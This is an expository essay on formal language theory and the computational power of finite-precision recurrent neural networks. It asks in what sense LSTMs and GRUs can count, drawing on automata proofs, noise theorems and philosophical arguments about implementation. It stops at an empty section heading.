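# What it means for a finite-precision neural network to count

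## Why does a network with fixed precision recognise only regular languages?

In theoretical computer science, to count means to keep a number that can grow without limit while reading a string of symbols, and to use it to decide something about the string. Checking that a text closes as many brackets as it opens is one such task. A neural network on a computer stores its numbers in a fixed amount of space, so there is a largest number it can hold, and a short argument shows that it cannot do such a task correctly on strings of every length. Yet researchers have trained networks on these tasks for more than two decades and report that the networks learn to count. Much of the apparent conflict comes from different uses of the words "count" and "finite precision".

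### Languages and the machines that recognise them

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as a and b, and a string is a finite sequence of those symbols. A language is any set of strings. A machine recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. If a machine answers correctly up to length 1,000 but wrongly on one string of length 1,001, it recognises a different language, which is the set of strings it does accept.

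The simplest recogniser is the finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and a transition table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. It reads the string once from left to right and accepts if it ends in a state marked as accepting. For example, two states, "even" and "odd", are enough to recognise the strings with an even number of a's, since each a switches the state and each b leaves it unchanged. The regular languages are those that some finite automaton recognises. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) explains that, intuitively, these are the languages that can be recognised with memory that doesn't grow with the length of the sequence.

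The standard example of a non-regular language is aⁿbⁿ, the strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's: ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Balanced brackets, as in (()()), are another. Both become easy with a slightly richer machine. A counter machine is a finite automaton with one or more integer registers that it can increase, decrease and compare with zero. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, write out a machine for aⁿbⁿ that has three states and one counter, starting at zero:

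| Current state | Reads a (counter +1) | Reads b (counter −1) |
|---|---|---|
| a-phase (start) | a-phase | b-phase |
| b-phase | dead | b-phase |
| dead | dead | dead |

The machine accepts if it ends in the b-phase with the counter at zero. On aabb the counter runs 1, 2, 1, 0 and the machine accepts. It rejects aab, where the counter ends at 1, and abb, where it ends at −1. It also rejects aba, because an a after a b puts it in the dead state, which it can't leave.

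One counter can also recognise balanced brackets of a single kind, if a closing bracket read at zero sends the machine to the dead state. One counter is not enough for two kinds of brackets. The string ([)] has the right number of each bracket but in the wrong order, and the machine needs a stack to detect this. A stack is a memory in which the machine can read or remove only the most recently stored symbol. The machine stores each opening bracket on the stack, and at each closing bracket it removes the top symbol and checks that the two match.

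### The network as a machine

A recurrent neural network also reads a string one symbol at a time. What it retains is a list of numbers, the state h, and it computes each new state from the current symbol and the old state:

hₜ = R(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is a vector that encodes the t-th symbol, and R is a function whose weights are learned in training and stay fixed while the network reads. The network becomes a recogniser when we add a readout, a function that maps the final state to 1 (accept) or 0 (reject).

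Most of the research on counting concerns one such network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. It carries two lists of equal length, the cell c and the output h, and updates them entry by entry:

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of its old value the cell keeps. The input gate i, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the candidate g is added to the cell, and g lies between −1 and 1. The output gate o sets how much of the cell value passes into h, after tanh maps that value to between −1 and 1. The network computes f, i, g and o at every step from the current symbol and the previous h.

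When f and i are 1, and g is +1 on an a and −1 on a b, the cell equation becomes cₜ = cₜ₋₁ ± 1, which is the counter in the table above. When f is 1 and i is 0, the cell holds its value, and when both are 0, it returns to zero. The equation puts no limit on c, so any limit must come from how the computer stores it.

### From stored bits to a transition table

Suppose a network's complete state consists of d numbers of p bits each. For an LSTM, this state includes both lists, c and h, and for a network with several layers, it includes the lists of all the layers.

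1. There are pd bits in total and each has two possible values, so the memory can take at most 2^(pd) different values.
2. The next memory value depends only on the current one and the symbol that arrives. One could therefore run the update once for every combination and write the results into a table with at most 2^(pd) rows and one column per symbol.
3. This is the transition table of a finite automaton. Its starting state is the network's initial memory value, and its accepting states are the memory values for which the readout gives 1.
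4. The automaton and the network start from the same value and make the same move on every symbol, so they reach the same verdict on every string. The network's language is therefore regular.

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) states this as a proposition that follows immediately from the definitions. An LSTM of hidden size 3 stores three cell values and three outputs. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, that makes 192 bits and 2¹⁹² bit patterns, about 6.3 × 10⁵⁷. This somewhat overstates the true count, since some patterns do not encode a number and the outputs, h, always stay between −1 and 1. The transition table would be too large to write down, but the proof only requires that it exist.

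Step 2 assumes that the update is a function, so the same memory value and symbol always give the same result. With rounding, however, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + 2²⁴ rounds to 2²⁴, so (1 + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ comes to 0, while 1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) comes to 1. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, use this example to argue that the definition of the network should include the full rules of the number format, its arithmetic semantics. Hardware and compilers sometimes reorder operations for speed, possibly in a different way on each run. If they do so inside an update, there is no definite answer to which language the network recognises.

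Conversely, every regular language has a recurrent network that recognises it. Siegelmann (1996) traces the finding that finite networks of threshold neurons can simulate finite automata to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in 1943, and *Minsky's neural automata* presents Marvin Minsky's construction of a net for any finite-state machine. Fixed-precision recurrent networks as a class therefore recognise exactly the regular languages, though a particular design may recognise fewer. Nowak and colleagues examine diagonal state-space models, a simplified kind of recurrent network in which each stored number is updated separately. With non-negative multipliers, these models cannot track whether the number of a's is odd or even if they use floating-point numbers, but they can if they use unsigned integers that wrap around to zero.

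The proof doesn't depend on the internals of R, so it covers the LSTM like any other recurrent network. It therefore conflicts with the main claim of Weiss and colleagues (2018), that a finite-precision LSTM can count without bound and a gated recurrent unit cannot. The two results cannot both be true of the same arithmetic. Nowak and colleagues list the 2018 paper among several that rely on finite precision without specifying the details of the arithmetic, and the conflict seems to lie in those missing details.

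### Why aⁿbⁿ defeats every finite automaton

It remains to show that aⁿbⁿ is not regular. Suppose an automaton with N states recognises it. There are N + 1 prefixes from a single a up to a string of N + 1 a's, so by the pigeonhole principle two of them, aⁱ and aʲ with i smaller than j, must lead to the same state. Reading i b's from that state leads to the same final state in both cases, so the automaton either accepts both aⁱbⁱ and aʲbⁱ or rejects both. But only aⁱbⁱ is in the language, so the automaton is wrong about one of them.

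The proof also shows that the automaton misclassifies some string of at most 2N + 1 symbols. For N = 2¹⁹², no computer will ever read a string as long as that bound, and the proof alone gives no reason to expect an error at any length that someone might test. Once aⁱ and aʲ share a state, each further block of j − i a's leads back to it, so an automaton that accepts aⁱbⁱ also accepts infinitely many strings with i b's and too many a's.

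John Myhill and Anil Nerode turned this kind of reasoning into a general criterion in 1957. A continuation w distinguishes two prefixes u and v if exactly one of the strings uw and vw belongs to the language. Two prefixes are in the same class if no continuation distinguishes them. The Myhill–Nerode theorem states that the language is regular if and only if the number of classes is finite, and that this number is then the number of states in the smallest deterministic automaton for the language.

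The language of strings with an even number of a's has two classes, while aⁿbⁿ has infinitely many, because i b's complete aⁱ and no other run of a's. If n is limited to at most N, the language has 2N + 2 classes, so the smallest automaton for n up to 100 has 202 states.

The same argument shows that counters cannot do everything a stack can. A configuration is the complete memory content of a machine at one moment, which for a counter machine is the control state and the counter values. After n symbols, a machine with |Q| control states and k counters that each move by at most one per step can be in at most |Q| · (2n + 1)ᵏ configurations. For fixed k, this bound grows like a power of n. But with two kinds of brackets, there are 2ᵐ strings of m opening brackets, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets. For large m there are more strings than configurations, so two strings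 must leave the machine in the same configuration. The machine then cannot tell which closing brackets are correct, and it makes the same error as the automaton. Weiss and colleagues give this proof for palindromes with a marked midpoint, and it also works for brackets.

### Analog noise leads to the same place

A network with real numbers in its state would escape this limit if its arithmetic were exact, but noise imposes the limit even without digital storage.

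Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, showed that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its state space like the smallest automaton for the task. In the restatement in *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, each state of the automaton corresponds to a closed region of the network's state space with a non-empty interior. The regions do not overlap, and each input symbol carries a whole region into the region for the next state. As a corollary, Casey showed that finite-dimensional networks with noise in their state can perform only finite-state computations. This result assumes that the noise is bounded, shifting the state by at most some fixed distance, and that the network always answers correctly.

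A volume estimate makes the corollary plausible. Suppose the state is three numbers between −1 and 1, and noise can shift each of them to any value within 0.01. If the same continuation should be accepted after one prefix and rejected after another, the two prefixes' sets of possible states must not overlap, because the network would treat a shared state the same way from then on. Each set fills a cube of side 0.02, and only about a million such cubes fit in the state space, so the noise limits how many prefixes the network can tell apart, much as coarse rounding would.

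Casey's original proof had a gap at this point. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, noticed that it relied on the false premise that a closed and bounded set has room for only finitely many separate regions with an interior. For example, infinitely many separate intervals fit between 0 and 1 if they run from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. The premise needs a minimum size for the regions. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, conceded the error and gave a corrected proof.

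Maass and Orponen (1998) proved a more general theorem under different assumptions. The network's states lie in a bounded region of Euclidean space, and after each step noise moves the state according to a probability density. This density may depend on the current state, and the noise in different units may be correlated, but the density must satisfy a fairly mild form of piecewise continuity. The network must answer correctly with probability at least ½ + ρ, for some fixed ρ above zero. Under these conditions, any language the network recognises is regular, however small the noise, even with arbitrary real-valued weights and unlimited computing time. They also proved a converse for bounded noise, that for each regular language there is a noise level below which some network recognises it with perfect reliability.

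Unbounded noise limits a network further. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, considered Gaussian noise and other distributions that can carry the state a long way, if only rarely. A network with such noise cannot recognise even the language of strings that begin with 0. At every step, the noise has at least some fixed probability c of putting the state somewhere unrelated to the past, so an early symbol's influence on the probability of acceptance shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − c per step. If c = 0.01 and the network must be right at least 75 per cent of the time on every string, then after 69 further symbols the early symbol can shift the probability of acceptance by less than 50 percentage points, which is too little to move it from 75 per cent to 25 per cent. The network can therefore recognise only languages in which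 membership is determined by the last few symbols, apart from a finite list of short strings.

These theorems show that moving from digital to analog hardware would not lift the limit unless the analog hardware were free of noise. They do not describe a digital computer, where rounding always gives the same result for the same operands. An LSTM on ordinary hardware can hold the first symbol of a string indefinitely by keeping f at 1 and i at 0.

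### What the proof takes for granted

The digital argument assumes that the network has a fixed size, uses a fixed number of bits for each number, reads the string in a single pass, and has no memory outside its own state. Changing any of these assumptions changes the answer.

The expression 2^(pd) assumes that the network's size, d, is fixed. If a designer may supply a different network for each input length, with no limit on its size, then the networks can recognise any language, because the one for length n can contain a list of the right answers. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, grow in a more limited way, by storing a set of vectors for every symbol they read.

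The restriction to regular languages depends on the number of bits being fixed. A counter on a string of length n takes values between −n and n, so it needs about log₂(2n + 1) bits, and precision that grows logarithmically with n is enough to store it. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) proves that, with a number of bits polynomial in the length, a one-layer recurrent network can recognise the language of any machine with several stacks. The same paper also gives an upper limit on what such networks can do. A Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, can simulate a network with s-bit numbers in polynomial time and in space proportional to s or log n, whichever is larger. With unlimited precision and time, recurrent networks are as powerful as Turing machines.

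The single pass is the least straightforward of the four. Rereading alone does not help, since by a classical theorem a finite automaton that can move back and forth over its input still recognises only regular languages. Reading in two places at once does help, because a finite automaton with two reading heads can recognise aⁿbⁿ. It sends one head to the first b, then moves both forward in step, one over the a's and the other over the b's, and accepts if they finish together. The distance between the heads records the count, so no state has to hold it.

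*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) analyses a finite-precision recurrent model as a finite-state controller. Adding a tool with finite memory leaves the combined system finite-state, but with an external tape of unlimited length, the same controller can simulate a Turing machine.

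## If every real computer is finite-state, in what sense does any machine count?

The proof that a fixed-precision network is a finite automaton applies to any computer with a fixed amount of memory. Even a laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory, or more than 100 billion bits, can therefore recognise only regular languages unless it uses outside storage. Yet if a programmer writes a short loop to count the a's in a file, few people would object to saying that the laptop counts them. Whatever justifies saying this about the laptop might also justify saying it about a neural network.

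People have defended four answers. Some hold that the finite automaton is the only true description of the machine. Others treat the memory limit as incidental and judge the machine by an ideal version with unlimited memory. A third, structural answer is that a machine counts if some part inside it works as a counter. The fourth is that counting is observer-relative, so whether a machine counts depends on how someone chooses to measure it.

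Suppose the three-state machine for aⁿbⁿ stores its counter in one byte, which holds values from 0 to 255. The counter stays at 255 if more a's arrive, and a b that arrives when the counter is at zero sends the machine to the dead state. The machine handles aⁿbⁿ correctly up to n = 255. After 300 a's, however, the counter holds 255, so the machine accepts 300 a's followed by 255 b's and rejects 300 a's followed by 300 b's. It recognises a capped language, in which the number of b's equals the number of a's or 255, whichever is smaller. An automaton with 512 states recognises the same language.

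### The finite automaton as the true description

On the strict view, the byte machine is the 512-state automaton, and calling it a "counter" is imprecise. The best argument for this view is that the automaton gives the machine's exact answer on every string, including the one with 300 a's, where the unlimited counter machine gives the wrong prediction. Marvin Minsky made the general point in his textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967). As Shores (2009) summarises it in *The Abstract Machines of Computation Theory*, we can describe the structure and behaviour of a finite-state machine completely, without ambiguity or approximation.

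The finite automaton is an idealisation as well. Minsky called such machines highly idealised because they move in separate steps, whereas position, friction and other quantities in a real mechanism vary smoothly. A real laptop also flips a bit by mistake now and then, and eventually stops working. A regular language can contain infinitely many strings, nearly all of them too long for any laptop to read before it wears out. If we consider only the strings that a laptop could read in its lifetime, every language becomes finite, and the difference between regular and non-regular languages disappears.

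So anyone who holds the strict view ignores wear and noise but not the memory limit, and needs a reason for treating them differently. One fair reason is that memory size is part of the machine's design, while wear is not. That makes the strict view defensible, but its supporters can no longer claim that it simply describes the machine as it is.

### The memory limit as an accident

The alternative is to idealise further. Minsky argued that when the world does not fit a physical theory, we criticise the theory, but when a machine we have built breaks down, we blame its parts and repair them. We therefore judge the physical machine by the abstract one. In the same way, we can accept that a network is equivalent to a finite automaton and still judge it by an ideal machine.

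Computer science routinely idealises memory in this way. Theorists give the Turing machine unlimited time and memory so that no function counts as uncomputable merely because some device is too small. Some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains.

George Miller and Noam Chomsky sharpened the idea in 1963, in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, by imagining two devices. Device F contains the rules of arithmetic but has enough working space for only some calculations. Device F* is designed to do exactly those calculations. The two behave identically, but if F receives more memory, it handles more cases without further instruction, while F* needs a redesign. Miller and Chomsky argued that only F can serve as a model of a person, since people who run out of mental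 working space do better as soon as they have memory aids. Linguists call the stored rules competence and the actual, limited behaviour performance.

Miller and Chomsky mainly applied this idea to grammar. English allows clauses inside clauses, as in "that the fact that he left was unfortunate is obvious", and its rules set no limit on the nesting, but listeners soon lose track. Miller and Chomsky described a mechanical procedure that takes a grammar of a certain kind and a number m, and builds a finite device that can analyse sentences with up to m levels of nesting. For each sentence some m is large enough, and the grammar is the same for every m. In the byte machine, the largest value of the register corresponds to m.

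They also showed that the rules cannot be inferred from the language alone. A grammar can generate the strings with some a's, then one c, then some b's, by building them up from the middle. A finite automaton can recognise this language, but no finite device can recover the nested structure that the grammar assigns to all of these strings. A device might therefore recognise the right strings without using the rules we have in mind.

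Savitch, in *Why It Might Pay To Assume That Languages Are Infinite* (1993), gives a different reason for ignoring a limit, which is that doing so may shorten the description. Savitch calls a finite language essentially infinite if some infinite language agrees with it up to the length of its longest string and has a smaller description. For example, an automaton that accepts exactly the strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s and at most 100 symbols needs at least 101 states, because it has to track the length. Without the length limit, two states are enough.

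The same reasoning applies to aⁿbⁿ. The unlimited counter machine has three states and one counter. There are only finitely many machines of that size, so once the limit N is large enough, none of them accepts exactly the strings aⁿbⁿ with n up to N. A machine that does must therefore be larger than the unlimited one. Savitch proves that every reasonable class of descriptions has infinitely many essentially infinite languages in this sense.

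However, the result depends on which descriptions we allow. Savitch considers strings of 0s and 1s followed by a c and then the same string backwards, up to some maximum length. Dropping the maximum gives a smaller description if we use context-free grammars, which can express nesting, but not if we use finite automata. Savitch concludes that being essentially infinite is a property of how we view the finite data, not of an underlying reality. This weakens the argument against the strict view, because someone who accepts only finite automata as descriptions has no counter machine to compare them with.

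### Plus, quus and the register that stops

Saul Kripke raised a more basic difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which is that one can idealise the same finite behaviour in more than one way. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, states the problem with a function called quus, which gives the sum of two numbers if both are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. Suppose someone has so far added only numbers below 57. Their answers fit quus as well as plus, so something else would have to make it true that they meant plus.

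Kripke extended the problem to machines in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) describes. He began with finite automata, which can add but cannot multiply. To add two numbers digit by digit from the right, an automaton only has to remember whether to carry a 1. To multiply 10ⁿ by itself in the same way, it reads n + 1 pairs of digits and must then write n − 1 more zeros before the final 1. It therefore has to remember n, and the pigeonhole argument for aⁿbⁿ applies again.

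We could say instead that a calculator imperfectly carries out an unlimited program for multiplication, but it carries out a program for "nultiplication" equally well. Nultiplication gives the product for numbers below some N and zero otherwise, where N is larger than the number of particles in the visible universe. No one will ever do a calculation for which the two functions give different results.

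For the byte register, the rival functions are "add one" and "add one, but stay at 255". They agree until the register reaches 255, and anyone can check that the register then follows the capped one. In a larger register, the difference can be as hard to observe as in Kripke's example. A 64-bit register that goes up by one a billion times a second would take more than 580 years to reach its maximum.

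Kripke objected to the reply that the machine would carry on adding if nothing went wrong, because whether something has gone wrong depends on what the machine is supposed to do. In Burgess's account, we can call an object malfunctioning only when we consider it as an implementation of a particular program, and "is malfunctioning" does not name a physical property of the object. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, applies this to a computer that one day gives 5 as the sum of two large numbers. The output is an error if the computer is running a program for addition and correct if the program is for quaddition, so we cannot use the output to find out which program it is. The byte register adds a further problem, because at 255 every transistor still does what the circuit diagram specifies, so no part has failed.

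For some machines, the maker's intention may settle whether they count. An engineer who uses a byte to count the lines in a file intends it to count lines, and accepts its maximum as a compromise. Burgess agrees that we ordinarily avoid the problem with computers this way, and that we cannot do the same for brains, which no engineer designed. A trained network is an intermediate case. Its developers may intend it to recognise aⁿbⁿ, but they did not choose its weights, and it could have memorised a list despite their intention.

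One might also appeal to how the register works. It has eight similar stages, one per bit, each of which passes a carry to the next, and a ninth stage of the same design would raise the maximum to 511. This resembles Miller and Chomsky's device F. According to the lecture notes *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation*, Kripke responds to such appeals that the same doubt applies to the algorithm, and that a machine is finite and can break. Applied to the register, the objection is that nothing in the eight existing stages determines that a ninth would be like them. This seems right, but the appeal still shows that the register, unlike a list of 512 unrelated states, has a part that one can repeat to extend its range.

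Other replies appeal to simplicity, holding that the machine adds because addition is the simplest function that fits its answers. Kripke objected that no one has worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. Savitch's theorem makes this worry precise, since the simplest description changes with the class of descriptions. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis have proposed that some functions are more natural than others, independently of human measures. Burgess is incredulous about this, but asks whether Kripke has a more substantive answer. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, rejects the charge of circularity and argues that a minor elaboration of the standard account of physical computation is enough to escape it.

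Most of these replies appeal to something besides the register's physical behaviour, such as a purpose or a measure of simplicity, to attribute the unlimited function to the machine. We don't need that for the more modest claim that the machine has a part that counts up to 255, which leaves open what happens to aⁿbⁿ for larger n.

### A counter as a working part

The modest claim still needs a definition of what it means for a physical object to implement an abstract machine. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, which would make the notion of implementation nearly empty. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) reconstructs Putnam's argument and replies to it.

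Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Between 12:00 and 12:07, outside influences keep changing a rock slightly, so it is never in the same physical state twice. We can therefore label all its states in the first minute A, those in the second B, those in the third A, and so on. Under this labelling the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does.

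Chalmers replies that the labels only record one run. In a real implementation, the system would go from A to B however it reached A, and even if its surroundings had been slightly different. Transitions that don't occur on a particular run must also hold. The rock satisfies neither condition. The forum essay *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes the related point that one could match the steps of any computation with the integers 1, 2, 3 and so on in the same way, but the matching would only list the steps.

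Chalmers then shows that the stricter conditions are still too easy to meet. Suppose a device records all its inputs and has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. With suitable labels, this device implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. For example, a device that always outputs 0 would, if it had a recorder and a dial, implement an automaton that works out whether its input is a prime number and then outputs 0 either way. By the same construction, a device that merely stored its input and gave the right answers would implement our byte counter, however it produced those answers.

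Chalmers's solution is to make each state a list of components, with a rule that gives each component's next value from the old values and the input. He calls this a combinatorial state automaton. A physical system implements it only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and the regions affect one another as the rule requires. Finite automata of this kind are no more powerful than ordinary ones, but they are much harder to implement. A trick like the input recorder still works in principle, but every component would have to record all the others. With three components, the device would become about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger within 100 steps.

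In these terms, the byte counter has two components, a phase with three possible values and a count with 256. A machine implements it if it has a part for each component and the rule holds for all 768 combinations of values, including those that no string produces. A machine that stores 512 unrelated bit patterns accepts the same strings but does not meet this condition. A machine can therefore be a finite automaton and also contain a counter, and the second description is more informative.

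This does not mean that the machine recognises aⁿbⁿ. Chalmers requires the physical system to reproduce every transition of the abstract one. An unlimited counter goes from 255 to 256, which the register cannot do, so by this definition the register implements the capped counter, not the unlimited one. Chalmers raises a similar problem with lookup tables, which run out after some number of inputs. Whether a finite table implements an automaton depends on whether we excuse its failures after that point, and he asks whether a human being with a finite lifetime is any better off.

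For neural networks, the most serious objection is that requiring separate physical regions may be too strict. Chalmers raises this worry because a computer with virtual memory may keep moving a value from one physical location to another. A network could likewise spread a count over many entries of its state, each of which also carries other information. But if we drop the requirement entirely, any system that implements the plain finite automaton also implements the automaton with parts, and we lose the distinction between a counter and a list. Chalmers leaves open how far we can relax the requirement.

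Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* disputes the weight that Chalmers gives to transitions that never take place. The objection is about minds, where it may seem odd that unused connections should affect what a system experiences. It has less force for recognisers, because a claim about which language a machine recognises includes a claim about what it would do with strings no one has given it.

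Shagrir argues in *Computation Implementation Cognition* that one physical system can implement several automata at once. Chalmers accepts this and sees no harm in it as long as each description is objectively true or false. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir adds the condition that a computing system must have states that represent something. On this view, the byte would compute a count only if its value stood for the number of unmatched a's, which again raises the question of who or what determines what the value stands for.

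### Counting as a result of measurement

John Kolen and Jordan Pollack gave observers a much larger role. In *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* (1993), they argued that neither the number of a system's states nor the class of its language is an objective property. They developed the argument further in *The Observers' Paradox* (1995).

Their example is a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes r if the dot is in the right half and l if it is in the left half. Each turn produces a run of r's and then a run of l's. The dot spends equal time in the two halves, so the two runs differ in length by at most one. At any one speed there are at most three different pairs of runs, but slower wheels give longer runs. Wheels of all speeds together produce a language very close to aⁿbⁿ, which is context-free and not regular.

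If the observer instead divides the circle into three regions and writes r, c or l, the same wheels produce three runs of nearly equal length. This language is context-sensitive, and no machine with a single stack can recognize it. Kolen and Pollack obtain the same two results from a single simulated system whose speed varies slowly and chaotically.

The wheel stores no number, but it produces matching runs because the two halves of its circle are the same size. An output that looks like aⁿbⁿ is therefore weak evidence for a counter.

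The wider conclusion is less convincing. The non-regular language appears only if we allow wheels of arbitrarily low speed, an idealisation much like unlimited memory. For the single system, Kolen and Pollack plot the lengths of neighbouring runs, up to several hundred symbols, and take the diagonal line in the plot as a sign of a context-free language. Kripke's problem applies here too, since a regular language that limits runs to some length beyond those plotted would give the same plot. The observer also has less freedom with a recogniser than with a wheel, because the recogniser's designers fix the alphabet and the accept-or-reject readout before anyone tests it.

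The observer's choices do matter when describing the inside of a network. Even a very small LSTM has too many possible memory values to list, so a researcher has to group them. A coarse grouping may show a handful of states, while a finer one may show a long chain that looks like a counter. Chalmers would say that each description is still either true or false of the network. That seems correct, but it does not settle which one the researcher should report.

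### Evidence about a network

Suppose a trained LSTM has given the right answer on every string tested for aⁿbⁿ, up to n = 1,000. On the strict view, this shows that the network is a finite automaton that agrees with aⁿbⁿ on those strings. Tests on longer strings can raise the lower bound on its number of states or reveal its breaking length, which is the length of the shortest input it gets wrong. No test could show that it recognises a non-regular language, because the proof rules that out.

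Anyone who regards the memory limit as an accident should be able to predict what happens when it changes. Miller and Chomsky's comparison suggests testing this by keeping the weights and giving each number more bits. If the weights encode a rule for counting and the number format only limits its range, the network should work on longer inputs without retraining. If it still fails at the same length, the weights are at fault, and we shouldn't credit the network with a competence hidden only by limited memory. A positive result would support the idealisation but not fully justify it, because Kripke's question arises again at the new limit.

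The structural claim requires evidence from inside the network, because a memorised list could produce the same answers as a counter. A researcher has to identify what carries the count, change it, and check that the network continues as if it had read a different number of a's. If it does, that is evidence that the network has a counter with a certain range, even if it fails on longer strings.

Given Kolen and Pollack's argument, researchers should state how they group the network's memory values, preferably before they look for a counter, and try other reasonable groupings. If the counter appears under only one grouping, that grouping may have produced it.

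## Which formal definitions allow a finite-precision network to count?

*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* cites Weiss and colleagues and Merrill's *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) for the view that finite precision reduces recurrent networks to finite-state machines. But Weiss and colleagues credit finite-precision LSTMs with "unbounded counting", and Merrill classifies the LSTM as strictly more expressive than finite automata.

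The LSTM result cannot hold for a fixed number of bits, so it must rest on another meaning of "finite precision". Weiss and colleagues motivate theirs with 32-bit floating-point numbers and 4-bit weights, but their argument does not assume a fixed number of bits. They conclude that the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, cannot count because its state stays between −1 and 1, whereas the LSTM's cell can grow. This difference separates the two networks only if the numbers have a smallest step but no largest value.

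Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, make this reading explicit. A value may have any number of bits before the binary point but only p bits after it, where p does not depend on the input. If p is 8, every value is a multiple of 1/256. Only 513 such multiples lie between −1 and 1 inclusive, so a GRU with d units, whose values stay in that range, has at most 513ᵈ states, whereas an LSTM cell can hold any integer.

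How far a network can count depends on which definition one adopts. The table also includes the Elman network, the simplest recurrent design.

| Definition | LSTM | GRU and Elman network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of bits | Up to a limit | Up to a limit |
| Fixed fineness, open range | Without limit | Up to a limit |
| Order of log n bits, with the extra bits extending the range | Without limit | Up to a limit |
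| Exact rationals, with gates that can reach 0 and 1 | Without limit | Without limit |
| Weights scaled towards infinity | Without limit | Up to a limit |

### Why an open range favours the LSTM

In the LSTM's cell update, cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ, the gates f and i are separate, so the network can keep all of the old value and add a whole unit to it, and no function squashes the sum afterwards. A GRU uses a single gate z for both jobs:

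hₜ = zₜ · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) · uₜ

The candidate u lies between −1 and 1, so the new state, a weighted average of u and the old state, also stays in that interval. To add the candidate at full strength, the GRU has to set z to 0, which erases the old value. Weiss and colleagues note that tying an LSTM's gates together by setting i to 1 − f removes its single-cell counter for the same reason.

An Elman network has no gates and computes hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b). One of its units can add a small amount for each a, but tanh compresses the total at every step. Training may find an amount small enough for the training strings, but longer strings push the unit out of the range where it can count.

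If we replace tanh with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others unchanged, the state can grow and the network can count. Each counter needs two registers, one for the steps up and one for the steps down, which the network compares. A single register can't go below zero, so on abb it would hold 1, 0, 0, and the network would wrongly accept the string.

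A bounded network can also count in ever smaller steps until it runs out of precision. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a GRU that divides a unit by some k at each symbol. With k = 2 and a starting value of 1, the unit reaches 1/256 after eight symbols, which is the smallest positive number when p = 8. The GRU cannot undo the division, so it needs a second unit to count down. Spreading the count over several units, like the digits of a binary number, raises the limit but does not remove it, because the number of units is fixed.

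An LSTM's gates receive the cell value c only through h = o · tanh(c). With p = 8, tanh(c) rounds to 1 for every c ≥ 4, so the gates can distinguish a count of 0 from a count of 1, but not 4 from 5. Testing for zero is enough to recognize aⁿbⁿ. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the network can keep the number of a's minus the number of b's in one cell and the number of b's minus the number of c's in another, and test both for zero. It cannot reliably compare two large counts in separate cells unless its designer removes the tanh.

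Ordinary hardware does not space numbers evenly, as the formal argument against counting in GRUs assumes. Floating-point numbers lie closer together near zero, and about half of all 32-bit values, or two billion, lie between −1 and 1, the range of a GRU's state. An LSTM cell that counts up from zero in steps of 1 passes through fewer than 17 million values before further additions have no effect. A GRU on a real computer therefore has plenty of distinct values available, and the formal argument does not apply.

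Weiss and colleagues also give a more convincing, practical argument. To count, a GRU must set its gates to precise intermediate values at every step, whereas an LSTM only has to push its gates to their extremes. The argument fits their experiments, in which trained LSTMs counted much further than trained GRUs.

### Saturation, and why coarse numbers can help

A gate is the output of the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which approaches 1 as x grows but never reaches it. A network is saturated when its weights are so large that the gates and squashing functions take their extreme values.

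With p = 8, this does not require very large weights. For example, σ(7) ≈ 0.9991, which rounds to 1 at the nearest multiple of 1/256. The forget gate is then fully open, and the cell keeps its exact value.

With finer rounding, the same gate stays slightly below 1, so the cell loses a little of its count at each step. If f is 0.9991 and the network adds 1 for each a, the cell approaches 1/(1 − f), or about 1,100, and never passes it, however many a's arrive. The LSTM with fixed weights counts without limit under the fixed-fineness definition partly because the rounding is coarse enough to turn a gate value just below 1 into exactly 1.

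### Logarithmic precision

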